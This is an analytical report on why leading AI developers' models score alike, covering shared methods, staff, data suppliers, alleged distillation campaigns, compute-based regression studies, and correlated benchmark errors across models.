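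Transcripts of older and newer agents attempting the same tasks give some hints about error recovery. On one Django task, GPT-4 produced 28 syntax errors in 36 actions and failed. Claude Sonnet 4, in the same harness, had no syntax errors to recover from. It made one edit, checked it several times and succeeded. On a task from the astronomy library Astropy, Moonshot's Kimi K2 went through a series of failed fixes before finding one that worked, while GPT-4 went through a similar series and never found one. These are single examples, and the two models in the Astropy comparison used different harnesses.

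The claim that several developers improved recovery at the same time rests mainly on their rising scores, which don't distinguish better recovery from fewer errors. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 60% of its errors completes a 50-step task 82% of the time, and so does one that gets 98% right and repairs 80%. Recovery probably improved at more than one developer, since GPT-4 often got stuck on errors that later models from several companies could fix, but there is no good evidence that it improved by similar amounts or at the same time.

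## What developers share: methods, data, staff and computing power

By early 2026, several developers had models that could reason at length, use tools and recover from at least some of their errors. These developers read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers, buy similar chips and sometimes train models on each other's output, although each could have worked out how to build such a model alone. If a new method reaches all of them within months, their scores should rise at about the same time.

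Some parts of model development spread between developers more easily than others. *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (Raffel, 2025) describes five groups of specialists. One designs the network and its training method, one prepares the text the model first learns from, one trains it to handle requests and use tools, one runs the computing systems, and one works only on prompts. Developers can learn a training method from a few pages of a paper, but they can't get a carefully cleaned dataset or a reliable cluster of thousands of chips that way.

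### Published papers and open weights

When a developer publishes a method, every rival gets it on the same day, but they still have to test it and use it in a training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) allows about three months for the run alone, even if a company knows exactly what to do.

The best-documented shared methods are those DeepSeek and Moonshot published for training reasoning models, and larger companies could use them too. Epoch AI points out that developers with far more computing power still follow the academic literature, so larger and smaller developers copy each other.

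Open weights are a trained model's parameters, posted for anyone to download. Other developers can use them to see how the network is built, run the model, change it or generate training data. They do not include the original training data. After DeepSeek released R1 this way, several other Chinese developers did the same. Baidu, previously committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as a reason for opening ERNIE 4.5.

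Published work explains less of the similarity in scores between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models form most of the near-ties. All three built on the same older papers, which introduced methods such as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. But the three companies keep the weights of their best models private and reveal little about their recent training methods.

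### Knowing that something works

A developer can also learn from a rival's success without seeing the method. Once one company shows that a result is possible, others can put money and staff into reproducing it with much less fear that it can't be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners achieved after the first had done it.

For example, within seven months a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew the general design but not the exact architecture or training methods. Its system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half as much computing power.

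OpenAI's o1 had a similar effect on language models, with six other developers releasing reasoning models within six months. The Epoch AI essay repeats hearsay that Anthropic needed only about two weeks after the o1 announcement to reproduce the method, though Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so gaps between releases don't show exactly how far apart the companies were.

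Developers still need to run experiments even when they know a method works. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could copy finished training recipes, most of those experiments would be unnecessary.

### Staff who change employers

Researchers who change jobs take their experience with them, including their knowledge of what failed, which companies rarely publish. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Epoch AI cites moves from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI as another example. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids taking confidential material, but researchers remember which experiments worked.

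Higher pay attracts researchers to the richest developers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves should therefore do more to keep the leading American companies level with each other than to help Chinese developers catch up.

Staff who move between developers could spread methods very quickly, since a new employee can describe a useful idea in the first week. The effect on coding scores is unclear because nobody has traced a rise in a score to a particular hire. If Raffel is right that semi-isolated teams build many frontier models, most people who leave know only part of how a model was built.

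### Common sources of code, data and training tasks

Developers can all build training tasks from the same public code, or use open collections such as SWE-Gym. They also buy data from some of the same companies. Scale AI, which sells labelled training data, worked for both Google and OpenAI. In June 2025, Meta, a competitor of both, agreed to buy 49% of Scale. Reuters then reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and OpenAI also wound down its work with the company.

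A supplier that serves several developers can spread an advance among them without revealing one customer's secrets to another. It learns which kinds of tasks its customers want more of, then offers similar tasks to everyone. Developers that buy these tasks would train their models on similar skills in the same months. But the contracts are private, so there is no good estimate of how much training material OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have in common.

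### Training on a rival's model

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions or tasks to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which requires no exchange of methods. Companies commonly use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, but most leading developers forbid customers to use it to build competing ones.

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and the companies allegedly bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

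| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens (calculated) | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding agents, tool use |

The token counts assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from researcher Nathan Lambert. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models, so the alleged Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns were easily large enough to matter. The alleged DeepSeek campaign was much smaller, but part of it served a different purpose. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which provides a reward for reinforcement learning, and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished responses.

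The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, tool use and coding, the same abilities that raised the scores according to the shared-advances explanation. They could also change direction quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It says the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence because Anthropic did not release the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports export controls on chips and used the case to argue that Chinese progress does not show that the controls have failed.

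### What the accused companies answered

CNN asked the three companies to comment on the February accusations, but its report contained no reply from them (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). DeepSeek had also not commented publicly on a similar accusation OpenAI had made to a congressional committee earlier that month.

In July, the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its model Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who said the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 came out on 15 July. Other experts objected that the government had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

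Xian's point makes it unlikely that Moonshot built all of Kimi K3 from Fable 5's answers. It does not rule out a smaller contribution from those answers late in training, or distillation from earlier Claude models. Some people had access to Fable 5 before July. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 17 June that already included a score for Fable 5.

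On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The campaign allegedly used special prompts to make OpenAI's models reveal their hidden reasoning. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, it began on 1 July and reached up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By then Kimi K3 had been out for more than a week, so the busiest part of the campaign could only have helped later models. OpenAI was not sure that everyone involved belonged to one group, but linked a core group to Moonshot.

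In another report, Anthropic said Moonshot had secretly passed nearly 300,000 requests from its users to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, Anthropic also claims that Moonshot later trained Kimi on those answers. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims of industrial-scale distillation as groundless and said the practice is common worldwide, including in the United States (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

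Evidence from sources other than the American developers suggests that distillation from American models is widespread in China, but it does not show how much distillation improved any particular frontier model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents and found that the practice had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes these documents, which mostly concern smaller models.

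### How much distillation can add

Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, transfers some abilities better than others. DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on output from R1. As the models got smaller, their scores fell at very different rates on AIME and MATH, which test mathematics, and GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
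|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores nearly as high as R1 on MATH but 22 points lower on GPQA. A developer could therefore use distillation to come close to a rival on one benchmark without matching the rival's overall performance.

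Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs to reach broadly similar ability by a factor of several, though probably less than ten. Lambert adds that a model usually has to learn reasoning through its own trial and error, so the developer still needs training environments and large-scale reinforcement learning.

Distillation is a plausible reason why Chinese developers stay near the frontier, but it doesn't explain the near-tie between Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 well. Both are American models, and the documented accusations all concern Chinese companies copying American models.

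### How long open models take to catch up

The delay between closed and open-weight models roughly measures the combined effect of all these channels. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026. An earlier version of the estimate was three months and about 7 points.

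Four months is a loose upper limit on how long useful methods take to spread. By the time an open model matches a closed one, its developer has found a way to reach that level and finished training. Some of the delay comes from having fewer chips, so the methods themselves may arrive sooner. But a developer can catch up through distillation without learning the original method, and closed developers may hold back a finished model for months before release.

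Other comparisons put open models anywhere from about three months to more than a year behind closed ones. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. The delay was about seven months on a furniture assembly test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML and found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came only four months after o1-preview.

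Public benchmarks may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models* compared them with private benchmarks and concluded that they understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's figure, the true delay would be closer to eight months. According to the same analysis, however, testers often run open models through outside providers, which can lower their scores and exaggerate the gap on private tests.

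Even if the four-month estimate of the delay is accurate, it does not mean that open developers could reach today's frontier in four months. The delay compares an open model with an older closed model at the same level, while the 8-point gap compares it with the newest closed model. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

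Catching up can also take longer in some skills than others. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks. Both can be true because a model can score well on general benchmarks without being equally good at hacking.

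The leading closed developers are much closer to each other. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out within two weeks in February 2026, and Epoch AI gives them 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6 points. None of the developers had access to the others' weights or recent recipes, but all had very large amounts of computing power.

### Computing power and the study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of computing power, shared methods and private methods. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They then fitted this equation:

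ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is the number of calculations used to train it. The term δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures progress that all developers shared. The term ν depends on the developer and captures lasting private advantages, the "secret sauce" of the title. The term ε is the remainder, which is specific to each model. The team estimated c as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

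The estimate for β was 0.79, so ten times more computing power multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79, or 2.2. A model that scored 50% would rise to about 69%.

The equation also converts better methods into an equivalent increase in computing power. Models from the last period had a δ of 0.69 relative to the first, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much computing power to get the same score. The estimate for the middle period was almost the same, at 0.70, so nearly all the measured gain came before mid-2024. When the team included only major developers, the shared gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

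Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much each factor mattered. This method adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Computing power explained 32% of the differences among all 809 models and 45% among those from major developers. Developer effects explained 14–18% in the main results and up to 34% in smaller groups of models. Shared progress explained 3–10%, and 32–47% was specific to the individual model.

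Shared progress explains little of the difference in scores between models from the same period, partly because it helped every developer. A method that raised every model's score by the same amount would explain none of that difference, even if it produced most of the improvement since the previous period.

Computing power mattered much more at the frontier. It accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of GPT-4.5's, the best of the last. The table below shows what changed, in logits, between these two models and between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%.

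| Source of change | Best models, Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest models above 15%, Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

OpenAI used about 5,000 times more computing power for GPT-4.5 than Meta used for Llama 2 70B, which is more than enough to account for the whole improvement in score. Better methods mainly reduced the computing power that small models needed. Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the computing power, and shared and private methods contributed about equally to that reduction.

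These results suggest why rivals score close together. Suppose one developer scores 75% and another has half as much computing power but equally good methods. With β at 0.79, the second developer would score about 70%, a difference that would be barely detectable in a single test on a 500-task benchmark. With a tenth of the computing power, it would score 58%. Companies that can all afford large training runs should therefore get fairly similar scores, even if they share no secrets.

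### How far the study applies to coding

The study can't directly explain the coding scores, because it measured knowledge and reasoning on MMLU-Pro and its data end in March 2025, five months before Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out. Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the computing power those models use while answering. When they included these models, frontier progress appeared to depend less on the size of the training run, although that remained the largest factor.

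Private methods may matter more for coding than for general knowledge. When the team repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, shared progress had the same effect as 11 times the computing power, instead of 7.5 times, and developers' own methods played a somewhat larger role. Programming is like mathematics in that developers can check answers automatically and train for the subject directly.

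The figures for closed models are also uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how much computing power they use, so the team relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, also speculative, is only 5 × 10²⁶. If the GPT-4.5 figure were ten times too high, the contribution of computing power in the table would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 logits, and other factors would have to account for the difference. Removing the 16 models with LifeArchitect.ai estimates did not change the main pattern, but those 16 include the closed models that matter most for the near-ties.

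For the same reason, the study provides little evidence on whether OpenAI has better methods than Anthropic. Its estimates imply that OpenAI uses computing power about 10 times as efficiently as small developers and Anthropic about 9 times, but both estimates are so uncertain that neither company is clearly different from small developers. The 809 models are also not fully independent, because most are modified versions of 211 base models.

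The equation may overstate the effect of computing power because it assumes that each developer's private advantage stays constant over time. If OpenAI improved its methods in the same years as it built larger models, some of the benefit of the better methods would appear as an effect of computing power.

Later models show that methods can make up for a large shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was trained with about one-eleventh as much computing power as GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 still came within 2 ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Published methods and private improvements helped, and distillation may have too, but the scores don't measure how much each contributed.

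### The record of simultaneous invention

The newsletter AI Central said that OpenAI and Google had independently developed their common focus in September 2026. The history of invention makes that plausible. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed. They argued that inventions combine existing things, so once people have boats and steam engines, someone is likely to build a steamboat.

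The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 discoveries that more than one person or team had made independently in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). Of these, 179 involved two people or teams, and the rest involved three or more. Merton considered this the normal pattern in science. The legal scholar Mark Lemley reached a similar conclusion about famous inventions in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876.

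By 2024, several AI developers had what they needed to build reasoning models, including strong language models, published reinforcement learning algorithms, problems with checkable answers and enough chips, so it would have been surprising if only one had succeeded. The historical lists of simultaneous inventions are imperfect, though, because they count inventions as the same if they do roughly the same thing, even when they work differently, and because it is often hard to prove that the inventors knew nothing of each other's work.

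All seven early reasoning models came out within 165 days. If each developer had succeeded at a random time in a two-year period, the chance of this would be only about 1 in 1,300, so something must have linked their timing. The necessary ingredients may have become available to everyone at about the same time, or OpenAI's announcement may have prompted the others to hurry. Both probably happened, but only the first counts as independent discovery.

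Details of the models help to distinguish copying from shared circumstances. Teams that start with the same ingredients should arrive at the same main idea but differ on choices where either option was reasonable. DeepSeek and Moonshot did this, using nearly the same central method but making opposite choices about trained judges and multiple-choice questions. A team that trains on a rival model's answers is more likely to also pick up that model's peculiarities, including its mistakes.

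## Whether equal scores come from similar models

Developers that share methods, data and staff could produce models that are alike in much more than their total scores, or models with different strengths that happen to earn the same score on one test. Comparing the models' results on many benchmarks, and the particular questions each gets wrong, helps to tell these cases apart.

### How many benchmark scores become one number

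A model's score in mathematics is a good predictor of its score in coding. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The comparison covers 17 benchmarks by one of Epoch AI's counts and 15 by another, and some pairs may have had only five models in common.

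The ECI builds on this agreement. It applies the test designers' logistic curve to whole benchmarks, with a general ability, C, for each model, and a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, for each benchmark:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the available scores, so a model doesn't need scores on every benchmark, but it needs them on at least four. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

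In a made-up example, one benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, and another has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1.

| Model's ECI | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 88% | 38% |
| 155 | 95% | 50% |

The same 5-point difference in ability produces a gap of 7 points on the easier test and 12 on the harder one. The formula implies that two models with the same ECI should get the same score on every benchmark, apart from random error. If their scores differ by more than that, the models have different strengths. A highly specialized model can have a low ECI and still be excellent in its own field.

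### What remains after general ability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, such as 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, so it works as a measure of general ability.

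The second component was barely larger than expected from random data. Its weights were positive for tests in which agents do office work or operate a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative for questions about videos (−0.35) and the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Anthropic's and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". This pattern matches the common impression that Anthropic concentrates on agents and coding.

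Both results are approximate. Most models had not been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models. These estimates may make the models look more alike than they are.

One dominant component could arise in either of two situations, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so a developer that raises it improves its model at everything. Two models with equal coding scores would then be about equally good at mathematics too. In a contingent world, each skill needs separate training. Scores still rise together, because customers want models with many skills and developers can afford to train for all of them. Equal coding scores would then show only that two developers had trained for coding with similar success.

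Epoch AI considers the Claudiness component slight evidence for the contingent world. It considers the large sums that developers spend on specialized training data stronger evidence, though such training could also improve other skills. In a contingent world, the near-ties could come from developers competing over the same targets, without any common ability behind the scores.

### Whether one dimension describes models of the same age

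Newer models beat older ones at almost everything. A dataset that covers many years will therefore show strong correlations between benchmarks, even if models released in the same month have quite different strengths. Epoch AI mentions this problem with its own correlations, and Krakauer (2026) measured its effect in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. For 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variation. After Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, it explained 77%.

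Krakauer also analyzed models from different periods separately, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems.

| Period | Models | Variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, developers improved all skills together while they were mainly building larger models, and skills began to diverge when reasoning models arrived. But the last period has only four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that the data cannot confirm a second dimension. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would typically explain about 60% of the variance, so the observed 64% is weak evidence of any pattern. When Krakauer added the models one by one to a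 single dataset, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout.

A single number therefore works well for comparing a 2023 model with a 2025 model, but is much less reliable for describing how two models from the same week differ.

### Equal in coding, unequal in science

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared coding and science scores for 34 models from ten developers. Most of the scores come from the developers. Amin reports that the five best models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other on that test but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. However, the SWE-bench gap is 0.9 points according to the scores in Amin's table.

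| Model | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 94.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 80.0% | 93.2% |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so two independent scores at this level must differ by about 6 points to be distinguishable. For the widest gap among five models, the threshold is about 8 points, because that gap is the largest of ten pairwise gaps. The observed gap of 9.1 points exceeds this threshold.

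Part of the contrast comes from how Amin chose the models. The five best models on any test are bound to be close together on that test. The five best on GPQA Diamond in the same table are within 3.0 points of each other on that test and 4.6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. This contrast is weaker, but the models are again further apart on the other test.

Test settings also affect scores. GPT-5.4 scored 84.2% on GPQA Diamond at its standard reasoning setting and 92.0% at its highest. That 7.8-point difference involved no change in the model's training, so some of the 9.1 points may reflect how long each model reasoned.

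Amin also fitted a line that predicts each model's science score from its coding score. On average, Google's models scored 5.5 points above the line and OpenAI's 3.1 points above, while Anthropic's scored 6.9 points below. These differences are in the same direction as Epoch AI's second component. But models from one developer can differ just as much. Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.5 points above the line and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below it, although their coding scores were 1.2 points apart.

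Amin explains these patterns through a speculative analogy with phase transitions in physics, but the spreads don't depend on the analogy. The tie at the top ended soon after the data were collected, when Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified in April 2026.

### When models make the same mistakes

Several studies have found that models with equal scores often fail on the same questions, though they could reach those scores by failing on different ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,125 questions based on real research projects, such as working out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. They compared GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best models from four developers. In chemistry and physics, the models did well and badly on the same types of problem, with correlations above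 0.8 for every pair. On a set of 22 questions about making a class of porous materials, all four made the same mistake on four questions. Song and colleagues suggest that similar training data and objectives are the likely cause.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison of which wrong answers models choose, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different developers.

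When models share errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Shared data or simply hard questions

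Two models can fail on the same questions without sharing any training data, because some questions are harder than others. For example, two models that each answer 95% of the easy half of a test correctly and 65% of the hard half will each score 80%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, they will fail together on 6.25% of the questions, the average of 0.05² and 0.35². If every question were equally hard, that figure would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

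Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 80% of wrong answers and the other two attract 10% each. Two unrelated models that are both wrong will then pick the same option 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time. Tempting options could therefore account for all of the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues measured.

A partial correlation can correct for difficulty by comparing two models' results after removing the part that each question's average result predicts. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ten models. Among eight of them, the average correlation fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. But the data were people's ratings of how closely each answer matched a single reference answer, so the figures provide little evidence about factual mistakes or coding errors.

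To correct for tempting options, researchers can compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected on those particular questions:

κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares the wrong answers of every pair of 38 models on ten benchmarks. Among cases in which at least one of the two models was wrong, it counts how often both gave the same wrong answer. It then calculates κ, which is 0 if the two models agreed no more often than expected and 1 if they agreed completely. The expected figure depends on the two models' error rates and on how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answers as each other.

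The typical κ was about 0.14, so some excess agreement remained. Part of it may still come from the difficulty of the questions, because the calculation uses each model's overall error rate rather than its chance of failing a particular question.

Tieman and Markou also found that models that write alike tend to fail on the same questions, which difficulty does not easily explain. They compared the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to the benchmarks, using a compression program to measure similarity because texts that share patterns take less space when compressed together. The pairs with the most similar texts had an average κ of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the least similar. Every pair faced the same benchmark questions, so pairs that both write and fail alike probably have something else in common, such as training data or distillation. The relationship is weak, though.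 After accounting for the models' ability and how similar their answers were in meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.22.

Not all studies find such an excess. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. After accounting for overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The little that remained came mainly from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. Both results could be correct, because Ali studied only which questions models fail, while Tieman and Markou's measure also counts which wrong answer they give.

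Small samples make the question harder to settle. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 science questions. One comparison had only 12 shared errors, too few for its excess agreement to be statistically significant.

None of these corrections can detect a misconception that every model learned from the same web pages, because it produces the same pattern of wrong answers as a difficult question or a tempting option. Comparing the models' answers with human ones could help, since an option that misleads every model but hardly any human experts would suggest that the error came from the training data.

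### Overlap in coding tasks

Bug-fixing tasks have no answer options, but we can still compare which tasks each model solves. For the three models that tied on Senior SWE-Bench with 33 of 95 tasks each, the overlap is between two extremes:

| | Solved by all three | Solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if the results were unrelated | 4 | 69 |
| Observed | 13 | 55 |
| If all three solved the same tasks | 33 | 33 |

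Differences in difficulty could explain the increase from 4 to 13, since every model is likely to solve the easy tasks. The incomplete overlap doesn't prove that the models have different strengths either, because two runs of one model also solve somewhat different tasks. In Liu and Han's experiment, however, switching to another model changed twice as many outcomes as repeating a run. Random variation therefore doesn't fully explain why models differ in which bugs they can fix.

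### Closeness on tests with room to improve

Scores can bunch together near a test's maximum, so harder tests give a better idea of how close the leading models are. On MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees. The 25 programs range from small utilities to large tools for bioinformatics and cryptography.

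The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports the results in the first row of the table below. The other rows cover newer benchmarks, two of which test professional work outside software.

| Benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | Claude Opus 4.7, 56% | GPT-5.5, 44% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 32% | 24 |
| Snorkel AI's test of code quality over successive changes | Claude Opus 5.5, 29.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 32.1% | not compared here | 2.5 |
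| Agents' Last Exam v1.1, professional tasks | Claude Opus 5.5, 43.4% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.6% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 45.9% | 3.3 |
| GDP.xlsx, spreadsheet analysis | Claude Opus 5.5, 30.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 22.9% | Gemini 4 Argon, 38.3% | 15.4 |

The gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is much wider on MirrorCode than on SWE-bench Verified, where Amin lists their scores as 87.6% and 80.6%. Converting the scores to logits removes most of the effect of the 100% ceiling, and the gap is still about twice as large on MirrorCode (1.0 against 0.5). But MirrorCode has so few programs that a 12-point difference is only three of them, and even the 24 points between first and third place fall just short of the roughly 27 needed for statistical significance.

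The best runs were also more alike than the averages suggest. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, quotes the MirrorCode paper's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines. Across all the models tested, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run. According to The Decoder, no model solved any of the largest programs, but the paper reports success on some programs larger than gotree. Memorization may have helped, since all the original programs are open source. Epoch AI saw no signs of memorization for several programs that models rebuilt, and saw such signs for others that models failed to rebuild.

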